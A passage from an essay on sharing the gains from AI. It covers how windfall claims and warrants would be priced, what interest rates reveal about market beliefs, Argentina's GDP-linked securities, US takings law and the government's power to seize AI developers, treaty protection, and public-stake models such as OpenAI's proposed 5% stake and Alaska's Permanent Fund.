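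More worryingly, the warrant could give the Foundation a reason to favor risky decisions. Suppose that in 2039 the share price is nine times its 2025 level, and a risky release is equally likely to raise it to 15 times that level or cut it to twice that level. The average outcome is 8.5 times, so an ordinary shareholder should oppose the release. But the warrant pays nothing at nine times and a great deal at 15. If the warrant covers 10% of the company and the Foundation has kept its original shares, the Foundation's expected gain on the warrant is almost twice its expected loss on the shares. The directors wouldn't receive any of this money personally, which weakens the temptation to approve the release.

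### Why winners and losers would trade

People who agree about the odds can still value a windfall claim very differently. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) sets out the standard pricing formula, which multiplies the payout in each possible future by that future's probability and by how much a dollar will matter then compared with now, and adds up the results.

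A claim that pays $1 trillion with a probability of 5% is worth $50 billion to someone who values a future dollar as much as a present one, but only $5 billion to someone who would be so much richer in that future that a dollar would matter a tenth as much. We don't know how quickly money loses importance as people get richer, so the table uses two common assumptions.

| Holder's income in the windfall | Claim's value if a dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich | Claim's value if it matters a quarter as much |
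|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| The same as today's | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Ten times today's | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |

Suppose the major shareholders of AI developers expect to be ten times richer in a windfall, while a country with no developer of its own expects to be no better off. If the claim is worth $5 billion to the shareholders and $50 billion to the country's people, a sale at $20 billion gains the shareholders $15 billion and the country $30 billion. The gains are larger if the shareholders also think a windfall is less likely than the country does. Discounting the two values at 3% a year for a 15-year wait would reduce both by about 36%, so the claim would still be worth ten times as much to the country as to the shareholders.

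Few of the workers with the most to lose have spare money to buy such claims now. A government or pension fund could buy the claims for them, and a government might pay with something other than cash, such as land or electricity for data centres. But if AI also made food, medicine and housing very cheap, the people left out of the profits might be much better off too, and would have less reason to buy.

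Andrews and Farboodi point out that a dollar would have no value after human extinction, or in a world where everyone could already have whatever they wanted, so windfalls in those futures should add nothing to the price. If such futures account for two of the five percentage points, the claim is worth $30 billion to the country instead of $50 billion.

### What interest rates reveal about the odds

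If investors expected explosive growth, they should also care less about money in ordinary long-term bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to read the market's view of AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In the simplest version:

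real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of extinction + *γ* × growth in consumption

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar matters less as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, a *γ* of 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues treat as explosive, gives 31%. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries, they found that higher growth expectations went with higher long-term real rates. In the forum post that became the paper, they concluded from low 30- to 50-year real rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

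Low interest rates are much better evidence against a likely windfall than against an unlikely one. If a dollar matters a tenth as much when everyone is ten times richer, a 5% chance of that happening in 15 years lowers the value of a bond due then by 4.5%. This raises the bond's yield, the annual return to a buyer, by only about 0.3 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by about 4 points. An investor who thinks the chance is 5% can therefore accept that interest rates are informative and still buy windfall claims.

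Recent evidence also makes the direction of the effect less clear. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI forward. On a simple reading, the releases made investors expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or a slightly lower chance of extinction or limitless abundance.

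Another explanation is that investors expect the gains to go to a few people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. As Andrews and Farboodi describe this explanation, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, and the households whose saving sets bond prices expect to consume less.

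If this explanation is right, low interest rates are compatible with an imminent windfall, and they strengthen the case for trade. Shares would be cheap relative to their likely payout because their owners would already be rich when it came. People left out of the windfall would value the same payout much more. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) provides some support. Yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open models, which anyone could download, as might happen if investors expected open models to spread the gains more widely.

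This evidence is inconclusive, however. AI could also lower yields by improving US public finances, which would make government debt safer. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that competition to own wealth before advanced AI arrives could push interest rates up. A foundation should therefore not rely on bond yields to value a windfall claim.

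### Argentina's growth-linked securities

Governments have already issued securities tied to unusually fast growth, and Argentina's led to years of litigation. Argentina gave them to creditors in 2005 and 2010 when it replaced debt it had stopped paying. They paid only if the country's GDP was high enough and growing fast enough compared with an agreed path, as the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) explains.

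In March 2014 Argentina's government changed the year whose prices it used to measure GDP. Earlier official figures had put growth in 2013 at about 4.9%, but the new figure was 3.0%. This was just below the roughly 3.2% needed for a payment, so Argentina paid nothing for that year.

Four hedge funds holding about 48% of the euro securities sued Argentina in 2019. In the High Court's *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023), the judge decided that Argentina owed the payment. He ordered it to pay €1.33 billion plus interest from December 2014, according to 39 Essex's *Commercial Court rules in favour of holders of GDP-linked securities* (2023). The securities rose by as much as 51% that day, Bloomberg's *Argentina Loses $1.5 Billion UK Case Over GDP-Linked Bonds* (2023) reported, so investors had doubted that they would win.

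Argentina lost its appeal in June 2024, when the bill had reached €1.56 billion, according to Reuters (2024). If the increase was all interest, nine and a half years of delay cost Argentina less than 2% a year. The court had required Argentina to put €310 million, about a fifth of the bill, in escrow to appeal. According to the Financial Times report *Argentina loses appeal over $1.5bn payment to hedge funds*, the country was unlikely to be able to pay the full amount soon.

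Growth-linked securities are supposed to make a government pay when it can best afford to. Argentina's disputed payment was for a year of growth, but by the time of the appeal inflation was nearly 300%, and its lawyers argued that paying could endanger its other debts. Investors with similar dollar securities did worse, losing in a New York court in April 2024 because they had not followed the contract's steps for bringing a case.

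The holder of an AI windfall claim should therefore not let the issuer measure its own growth. The contract could fix the calculation method at the start, name an independent body to decide whether a payment is due, and require the issuer to deposit any disputed sum while a court decides. Argentina's case also shows the value of a court outside the issuer's control, although that court could order payment without being able to ensure it arrived on time.

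### When the payer or the statistics fail

A private seller might be unable to pay. A bank that sold the $1 trillion claim for $20 billion would owe more than any bank could pay, and its shareholders would lose only what they had invested. Sellers of options on a particular developer can solve this problem by depositing the developer's shares, which rise along with the payout. No deposit works as well for a claim on growth in general, because nobody knows which assets will gain most.

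A company can honor a warrant without cash by issuing new shares. But the holder may lose out if the company is acquired before the warrant pays. If a larger group bought OpenAI at five times its 2025 share price, a warrant that pays only above ten times that price would have no immediate value. Some contracts would let the warrant lapse, while others would make the buyer pay for the chance that the price would have risen further. The Foundation could use its veto over a sale to insist on compensation, whatever the warrant's terms turn out to be.

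Growth may become hard to measure. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to Chow and colleagues' argument on the grounds that "economic growth" is not really one thing. The same objection applies to any security that pays when growth passes a threshold. Suppose an economy produces $95 of ordinary goods and $5 of AI services. Over ten years, ordinary output rises to $120 at unchanged prices. The quantity of AI services grows a thousandfold while their price falls by 99.9%, so people still spend $5 on them.

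| Prices used to measure output | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|
| Those of the first year | 5,020% |
| Updated every year | About 70% |
| Those of the last year | 32% |

All three figures describe the same economy, so a growth-linked claim might pay a very large sum under the first method and nothing under the last. Argentina's dispute began with a much smaller change in method. Even a contract that specified the method could pay out for growth that brought nobody a windfall, because revenue from AI services in this economy never rises.

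The windfall clause largely avoids the problem by comparing profits with world output in the same year. A security could instead pay when the combined market value of AI developers passes a set share of the value of all listed companies. This trigger would miss growth whose benefits went to customers through low prices, but then the developers' shareholders would have no windfall to share.

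## Government seizure and what the law gives back

If the United States government took over an American AI developer, a foundation that owned shares in the company would have to rely on the general law of property. It has no contract with the government like the one that allowed Argentina's creditors to sue in London.

A government can take control of a company to different degrees. It can buy the company, take the shares from their owners, take the company's assets, or leave ownership unchanged and direct what the company does. The example in the table is the hypothetical foundation from the first section, which holds either 5% of a developer or a promise of 10% of its annual profits above $100 billion.

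| What the government does | Foundation with the shares | Foundation with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the company | 5% of the agreed price | A claim on a firm that the government may not run for profit |
| Takes the shares | Compensation, or a minority stake if the government takes only enough shares for control | The same claim |
| Takes the models, chips and data centres | 5% of a company that owns little except its compensation | Perhaps one payment, if the compensation counts as profit |
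| Directs the company's conduct | The same shares, usually at a lower price and without compensation | 10% of whatever profits above $100 billion remain |

American law protects a promise of future profits less than it protects shares. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had agreed to buy steel at less than the market price, but the government requisitioned the manufacturer's whole output for the First World War. The Supreme Court denied the buyer compensation because the government had taken the steel, and the buyer had only lost the benefit of its contract. If the government took an AI developer's models, a charity that had been promised a share of the developer's future profits would probably get no compensation either.

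### The June 2026 export-control order

The US government has already exercised control over Anthropic without taking ownership of it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's two most advanced models. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

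The government worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the evidence concerned minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Fortune (2026) reported that the warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. On June 26 the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

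The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had published three opinions that remote use of software is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. The government never published the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls its breadth unprecedented.

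Suppose two models bring in a fifth of a developer's profits. Closing them for 19 days costs about 1% of the year's profits, while closing them permanently costs 20%. The smaller loss would barely affect a foundation with shares or a promise, but the government could impose the larger one with the same kind of letter. The administration has since adopted an unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework is officially voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. If so, the government can already decide when a developer may earn money from its best models.

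### When the United States must pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". If officials take the property itself, they must pay for it, however good their reasons are. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins that growers had to hand over under a scheme to support prices. The government still had to pay, even though the growers might have received some of the proceeds later.

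The government may owe compensation for seizing a business even if the owners keep title to it. In 1943 it took over the country's coal mines to end a strike, and one owner, Pewee Coal, later recovered $2,241.26 for losses during the months the government was in charge. A president usually needs authority from Congress for such a seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because he lacked that authority.

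The government doesn't have to compensate owners for the effects of most regulation. To decide whether a rule goes so far that it amounts to a taking, courts weigh its economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. This test comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The tower would have brought the owner at least $3 million a year in rent. The owner received no compensation, partly because the terminal could still earn a reasonable return as it was.

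Anthropic would very probably have lost a claim for compensation over the June order. The order was short, it left the company's other models on sale, and courts rarely recognise a right to trade with foreigners. A permanent ban would make a stronger claim. But a law that limited an AI developer to its present profits would resemble the rule upheld in *Penn Central*, because it would leave the existing business alone and remove the entire windfall.

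Taxes can have a similar effect, and courts almost never treat ordinary taxes as takings. Near the end of the Second World War, the United States taxed excess profits at 95%. Suppose the invented developer earns $500 billion and pays 95% on everything above $100 billion. That leaves $120 billion, so the foundation's 5% stake brings in at most $6 billion instead of $25 billion. The promise would still bring in $40 billion if it were based on profits before tax, as the windfall clause is. A high profits tax is therefore one form of government intervention that reduces the value of a promise less than the value of shares, unless Congress taxes the payment too.

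Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax, payable in shares, that would take half the stock of the biggest AI companies for a public fund. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that this is confiscation and requires compensation, just as taking half of someone's house would. A supporting essay from the LPE Project presents the measure as an excise tax payable in newly issued shares, so no shareholder would hand over anything directly. Somin probably has the stronger case, because the government would acquire particular property, including voting rights, instead of a sum of money, but the question remains open. Without compensation, the OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from 22% to 11%, a loss of $139 billion at November's valuation.

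### What a court would pay for an uncertain windfall

Just compensation normally means what a willing buyer would have paid on the day of the taking. Courts measure the owner's loss, not the government's gain. Under *Olson v. United States* (1934), they also exclude value that depends on events that are possible but not reasonably probable. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude most AI windfalls. A listed company's owners can reply that buyers were already paying for the chance of a windfall, and a court would probably accept the share price as the best evidence of value.

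In the earlier example, a $500 billion company has a 4% chance of reaching $10 trillion. If the government seized a foundation's 26% stake, the foundation would receive $130 billion. That is a fair price if the government knows no more than investors do. But if officials had tested an unreleased model and put the chance of the windfall at 50%, they would value the stake at $1.3 trillion and could take it for a tenth of that. This is realistic, since Mayer Brown describes another developer showing the government its new models' capabilities before releasing them in June.

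The government's earlier actions can also lower the price. Courts ignore a fall in value caused by the planned seizure itself, but they might not ignore one caused by a separate regulation. If an export ban halved a developer's value and the government took the shares a year later, the owners would have to prove that the two measures were part of one plan to be paid the earlier value. Compensation may leave out any increase in value caused by the government's own urgent need. The Supreme Court allowed this in *United States v. Cors* (1949), which concerned a tugboat requisitioned in wartime. In a crisis, an army's demand for AI could account for a large part of a developer's value.

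Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, describes how the government could pay less by taking only Anthropic's Class T and Class F shares, which control the company but carry no right to profits. Porcaro thinks these shares' price might be far below the company's $1.4 trillion target valuation. Other shareholders might get no compensation, since they would keep their shares and had bought them knowing that the people in control might put other aims first. A court might well be sceptical of such a novel seizure. If it worked, charities that held Anthropic's non-voting shares would still own the same percentage of the company, but its directors would answer to the government.

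OpenAI's equivalent is the Class N stock, which the Foundation owns, so the compensation would go to the Foundation. The amount is very hard to predict. The stock pays no dividends, which suggests a low figure, but the Foundation could argue that it had lost the chance to sell its control to the other shareholders for tens of billions of dollars.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Shareholders can lose a company's profits to the government while keeping their shares. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee American home loans, nearly failed in 2008. A federal agency took control of them as conservator, and private shareholders kept their stock. The Treasury supplied capital in exchange for preferred shares with a 10% annual dividend.

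In August 2012 the agency and the Treasury replaced the 10% dividend with a payment of the companies' entire net worth above a small reserve. This "Net Worth Sweep" meant private shareholders would never receive a dividend. It came as the companies were recovering. Two weeks earlier, officials had received a report that the companies' latest quarterly profits exceeded the old dividend. The court opinion in *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*, published on FindLaw, gives the amounts.

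| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in the value of private shareholders' stock on the day of the announcement | $1.6 billion |
| Paid to the Treasury in 2013 | $130 billion |
| Owed for 2013 under the old 10% dividend | $19 billion |
| Extra payments to the Treasury by the end of 2022 | $151.2 billion |
| Jury's award to shareholders in 2023 | $612.4 million |
| Final judgment, with interest | $812 million |

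The shareholders' constitutional claims failed. Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025) explains that the companies had no property interest on which shareholders could base a takings claim, because Congress had given the conservator such broad powers. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that the agency had acted within its authority.

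Shareholders eventually won on a contract claim. Contracts under American law carry an implied duty of good faith, which also protects shareholders, and the jury found that the sweep had violated their reasonable expectations. An appeals court upheld the award in July 2026. According to KTMC, the law firm that represented many of the shareholders, this was the only claim to succeed in the many lawsuits over the sweep.

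The award was about 0.4% of the extra money that the Treasury received. That comparison exaggerates the injustice, because the companies might have kept much of the money as a reserve, and not every shareholder was part of the case. But the valuation method would be very damaging if courts applied it to an AI windfall. The trial court let shareholders claim only for the fall in the share price in 2012, when few investors expected dividends, and not for the dividends they might eventually have received. One group asked for $48 billion on other grounds, and the courts refused.

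Shareholders in the insurer AIG did worse. In 2008 the government demanded almost 80% of the company in return for a rescue loan. A judge ruled in 2015 that it had no right to take the shares, but awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. Two years later an appeals court decided that the claim belonged to AIG, not to its shareholders. If the government diluted a foundation's stake, the foundation would have to overcome the same objection, which also defeated the minority shareholders in *Rosson*.

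### Whether a holder abroad would do better

Foreign owners may also have treaty protection. Under more than two thousand investment treaties, states agree to protect one another's investors, and most of these treaties let an investor take the host government to arbitration. The arbitrators are usually three lawyers or former judges, and the government helps choose them but can't overrule them.

The treaties cover direct expropriation, in which a state takes the property, and indirect expropriation, in which it leaves the owner with title but removes nearly all the value or control. For indirect cases, recent American treaties use much the same test as *Penn Central*. A state may expropriate for a public purpose if it follows fair procedures, doesn't discriminate and pays "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation. The compensation must equal the market value just before the expropriation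 became known and be paid without delay in money the owner can use.

A US charity generally can't bring such a claim against the United States, because each treaty protects only investors from the other country. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so it can rely only on American law. A foundation in Singapore or South Korea could use those countries' trade agreements with the United States, but one in Britain, Germany or Switzerland would have no equivalent treaty to use. Moving the shares to a shell company in Singapore probably wouldn't help a US charity, because the United States can deny protection to an American-controlled company that does no substantial business where it is registered.

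A charity's claim might also fail because it received its shares as a gift. Many tribunals require an investor to have contributed something of its own. In *Quiborax v. Bolivia*, a shareholder who had paid nothing for his single share could not bring a claim, but the company that had paid for the other shares could. A foreign foundation would be safer if it bought its shares, even at a large discount.

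Security exceptions are a bigger obstacle. American treaties typically allow any measure that a government itself considers necessary for its essential security. India relied on a narrower exception after cancelling a satellite frequency contract with the company Devas. In 2016 a tribunal attributed 60% of the frequencies to military needs and excused India from compensating Devas's Mauritian investors for that share. Officials would almost certainly cite security to justify seizing an AI developer.

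Friendly foreigners can also claim under the Fifth Amendment, as the Supreme Court decided in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), so a holder abroad gains a treaty claim without giving up the constitutional one. But as of 2025 the United States had never lost an investment treaty case, and a foreign foundation with control over an AI developer would attract a security review. Moving an American foundation's shares abroad just to gain treaty protection therefore seems unwise. Spreading the shares across developers in several countries makes more sense, because an American charity is a foreign investor everywhere outside the United States.

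### Winning and collecting

The dispute over the Russian oil company Yukos led to the largest arbitration award in history. From 2003, Russia imposed enormous tax bills on Yukos, sold its main oil fields to a state company and drove it into bankruptcy. Its main shareholders were companies registered in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, one of which held shares to fund pensions for Yukos workers. The shareholders brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments.

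In July 2014 the tribunal in The Hague awarded the shareholders $50 billion, including about $8.2 billion for the pension company. It found that Russia had acted unlawfully, so they could choose between the value of their loss at the time of the expropriation, about $22 billion, and its value in 2014, about $67 billion. The tribunal then took off a quarter because Yukos had abused tax rules.

A foundation would want that choice. If a state unlawfully took 5% of the invented developer, compensation would be $20 billion at the company's present value, but $500 billion if the stake were valued after the company had reached $10 trillion. American constitutional law offers only the first figure plus interest. Even a sympathetic tribunal might struggle to calculate the second. The Yukos tribunal could estimate the company's later value from the share prices of other Russian oil companies, which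 had risen and fallen together. If one AI developer wins and its rivals collapse, an estimate based on the rivals' share prices would wrongly value the winner at almost nothing.

Yukos's shareholders then had to collect the money. A Dutch court cancelled the award in 2016, another restored it in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025. By then interest had raised the debt above $65 billion, and the shareholders had collected almost none of it. Creditors can usually seize only a state's commercial property abroad, not its embassies or warships. The United States normally pays when it loses in court, so Yukos is more useful for understanding how to deal with a government that has decided to defy the law.

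### Compensation below market value

Even a law-abiding state may pay much less than owners think their company is worth. Britain nationalised its aircraft and shipbuilding industries in 1977. Most of the companies had no quoted share price, so Parliament based compensation on what their shares would have fetched in the six months to February 1974. Retail prices had risen by about 80% by the takeover, but Parliament made no allowance for inflation. If a company's value had only kept up with prices, its owners therefore received about 56% of what it was worth.

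The former owners complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), the court accepted that a state must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. But it allowed less than full market value for a large economic or social reform, and gave Parliament wide freedom to choose the method of compensation. The court also held that British owners could not rely on the stricter international rules for foreigners.

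American owners have more protection because judges, not Congress, decide what compensation is just. A foundation with shares in a European developer might not have that protection. If a parliament based compensation on share prices from three years earlier, and the developer's value had since grown from $400 billion to $2 trillion, a foundation with 5% would receive $20 billion for shares worth $100 billion.

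### A fixed sum or a wider share

Revolutionary governments have often paid owners nothing for what they seized. When a government does pay compensation, it usually replaces a claim on the windfall with a fixed amount of money. This can benefit the foundation. In the example of the $500 billion company, there is a 96% chance that the company ends up worth only about $104 billion, in which case a foundation that received $130 billion for its 26% would have avoided a loss of about $103 billion. But if the windfall does come, the foundation has $130 billion instead of $2.6 trillion. It could invest its compensation in chip makers or rival developers, but it can't buy back into the company while the state owns all of it.

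A democratic state might share the windfall more widely than any foundation would. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, describes a public fund managed by an independent commission. The fund would pay a 5% annual dividend directly to Americans, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). A 5% dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 per person, far more than the OpenAI Foundation plans to give. Voters can also replace a government that distributes the money badly, but nobody outside the Foundation elects its directors.

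If courts required full compensation, however, the state would have to borrow most of the $7 trillion. At 4% interest the debt would cost $280 billion a year, leaving only about $200 for each American. If AI then produced a windfall that raised the companies' value fivefold, the dividend after interest would be about $4,300 each. Seizure with compensation therefore shares future gains but not the wealth that AI companies' owners already have. It also leaves taxpayers with the debt if the companies fail.

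A state does not have to pass the money on to the public. The Net Worth Sweep sent more than $150 billion in extra payments to the Treasury, which had no duty to distribute them to anyone in particular. Congress could also reduce or cancel a dividend from AI shares, so the public would still be relying on a promise.

Americans are also about 4% of the world's population. The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to benefit everyone, but a US fund would pay nothing to the other 96%. If the government took OpenAI at November's valuation and paid in full, the Foundation would have $278 billion, enough for a single payment of about $35 to each person outside the United States. If the Foundation had instead kept its shares until OpenAI was worth $10 trillion, even a stake diluted to 13% would have provided about $165 each.

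## Stakes held by governments or by the public

A government won't expropriate shares it owns in an AI developer, but a later legislature can spend the dividends on something else, and citizens usually have no legal claim to them. Giving the shares directly to the public removes that risk, although many people will sell theirs. Insiders also can't win over millions of separate owners the way they might win over a foundation's eleven directors.

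The 5% stake in the hypothetical developer, worth $20 billion, comes to about $59 for each of 340 million Americans. If someone offered $100 for each person's shares a year later, many people would accept. If the company then grew to $10 trillion, they would miss out on shares worth about $1,470 per person. Even owners who refuse to sell can lose their shares in a takeover, because a majority vote can bind the minority.

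### OpenAI's proposed 5% stake

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake in OpenAI to the Trump administration in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens. On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Altman had discussed the idea with President Trump and the commerce and treasury secretaries, according to GMA Network's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports*. Under the proposal, other leading American developers would also give 5%, and all the shares would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

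OpenAI would donate the shares, which were worth $42.6 billion at the March valuation and about $63 billion at November's. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) reports that the talks had left several questions open, including who would run the fund and whether its shares would carry voting rights. A deal would probably need an act of Congress.

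Altman's stated purpose is to give the public a share of the gains from AI. Trump liked the idea and said in June that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", as Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported. Investors quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) thought it looked more like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour. OpenAI had delayed the full release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request less than a week earlier, which gives the investors' view some support, though both motives could be genuine.

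No agreement appears to have followed by early December. OpenAI could still transfer the shares before its public offering, which may not happen until 2027. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* noted that no other developer had indicated it would join. Anthropic went public in November with about 5% of its shares in a fund it controls.

The payments would be small unless the other AI companies joined. A fund that held only OpenAI's $63 billion and paid out 5% a year would give each American about $9 annually. Senator Sanders' office values a 50% stake in the largest AI companies at $7 trillion, so a 5% stake would be worth $700 billion and, at the same payout rate, would give each American about $100 a year.

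Like the OpenAI Foundation, a government with shares would lose money whenever a safety delay lowered the company's value. On a 5% stake the loss would be trivial for a federal budget of about $7 trillion, but the political effect could be larger. Many voters would notice a cut in the $1,000 a year that Sanders' office promises, though few would notice a small cut in a $9 payment. A dividend large enough to share a windfall could therefore make safety rules unpopular. Sanders sees public ownership as an advantage here because his fund could also block company decisions that might harm Americans (Fortune, 2026). But the government can already restrict AI models without owning shares, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

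OpenAI might also have to repeat the offer. An analyst at the research firm Forrester expects other countries to demand similar stakes as a condition of access to their markets. If five more governments each received 5%, OpenAI would have given away 30% of the company, and countries with small markets would probably still get nothing.

### The Intel precedent

The US government already owns part of several companies. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel at $20.47 a share, in exchange for about $8.9 billion in grants. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that such federal money was often meant to be given without the government taking ownership. The government agreed to take no seat on Intel's board and to vote with the directors on most matters.

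The US government also received a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. A similar warrant could protect a holder of AI shares if the developer moved its best business elsewhere, because the move would entitle the holder to buy more shares at a set price.

By July 2026 Intel's share price had risen by nearly 400%, making the government's stake worth more than $40 billion, though chip shares had risen generally. Households have received nothing from the gain. Intel stopped paying dividends in 2024, and no law requires the Treasury to distribute the money if it sells the shares. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, warned in The Financial Express that such stakes make the government focus on its investment's returns instead of the public interest. The Intel deal shows that an administration can acquire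 shares quickly, but not whether the public will receive any of the profits.

### Shares for buyers everywhere

An American fund would leave out most of the world. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more AI companies sell shares to people, pension funds and governments in every country, under safety rules set by the host government. Some shares could carry far more votes than others, and each country's ownership might be capped at, say, 20%. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom regards present arrangements as a partial version of this model, which he proposes without great conviction.

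The argument for such stakes is that they rely on property law, which has been tested for centuries, rather than on a new and untested international body for AI. If powerful people in many countries owned shares in an AI company, they would have a personal reason to defend it against seizure. Rival governments would also have less reason to race against a company they partly own.

Like any promise, the host government's promise not to seize the company can be broken, and the temptation to break it is greatest once a windfall arrives. Bostrom suggests writing the promise into laws and treaties and placing some of the company's data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its word. The data centres would then be a hostage in Williamson's sense, but they would deter the host only while the company still needed them. A government worried about security might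 also refuse to let the company place them abroad.

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare the proposal's fairness with that of a nationalised American project. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A project whose gains went equally to all Americans would score 0.96, since about 96% of the world's people would get nothing. Taxes on dividends and share sales would spread some of the money more widely, including to people who own no shares.

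The obvious objection is that the poor have little to invest. Bostrom accepts this but replies that they would probably have even less influence under the realistic alternatives, and that governments or charities could buy shares for them. That is a good reply to supporters of nationalisation, but not to supporters of giving everyone shares. Someone who put $20 into the invented developer at its $400 billion valuation would have $500 if it reached $10 trillion and the stake weren't diluted. Dividing 5% of the company among everyone in the world would give each person only about $60 at that valuation, but the gift would reach people who couldn't spare $20, and they would lose no money if the developer failed.

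Buyers also pay for the chance of a windfall. In the earlier example of a company worth $500 billion, $400 billion of the price came from a 4% chance of reaching $10 trillion. People who buy at that price take on risk from the existing owners, who have already been paid for much of the possible windfall. Open investment spreads future gains more widely but leaves founders and early investors with the wealth they have when the sale begins.

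### Alaska's protected fund and unprotected dividend

Alaska has the best-known public fund of the kind OpenAI proposed. Since 1976 the state's constitution has required at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature can't spend the principal, and the fund had grown to more than $80 billion by 2025. But the constitution lets legislators decide what to do with the earnings, including how much to pay residents.

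| Year | Dividend per resident | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | The state paid the first dividend |
| 2015 | $2,072 | The state followed the formula in its dividend law |
| 2016 | $1,022 | The governor vetoed about half of the money |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Legislators added an energy payment when oil prices were high |
| 2025 | $1,000 | The formula would have given more than $3,500 |

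In 1999, 83% of Alaska's voters rejected a plan to spend some of the Permanent Fund's earnings on the state government. The fund's yearly dividend to residents was politically safe while oil revenue covered everything else. After oil prices collapsed, the governor cut the dividend, and in 2017 Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that residents had no right to the amount set by the formula. The legislature must approve the dividend each year. The 2025 dividend was the same dollar amount as the 1982 dividend but bought less than a third as much.

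Alaskans still benefit from the money the state keeps, because it pays for public services in a state without an income tax. But everyone receives the same dividend, so cutting it takes as much from a poor resident as from a rich one. A public AI fund could face a similar choice between services and dividends, since widespread job losses would reduce income tax revenue just as more people needed the dividend.

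Even if a fund's principal is protected, legislators may be able to spend much of the fund's value. Alaska treats profits from selling investments as earnings that legislators can spend. If a federal fund received $63 billion of OpenAI shares and later sold them for $500 billion, the same rule would protect only $63 billion. A 2018 state law limits yearly withdrawals to about 5% of the Alaskan fund's average value, but the legislature can change that law.

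A developer could put conditions on its gift by giving the shares to an independent trustee, who would pay citizens directly, or pay a charity instead if Congress tried to divert the money. Congress could still tax the payments or seize the shares, but it could not redirect the money through an ordinary budget.

### Russia's vouchers

From October 1992, about 144 million Russian citizens collected vouchers from the government with a face value of 10,000 roubles each, which they could exchange for shares in state companies, put into an investment fund or sell for cash. By the end of the programme in mid-1994, Russia had privatised about 15,000 medium-sized and large companies.

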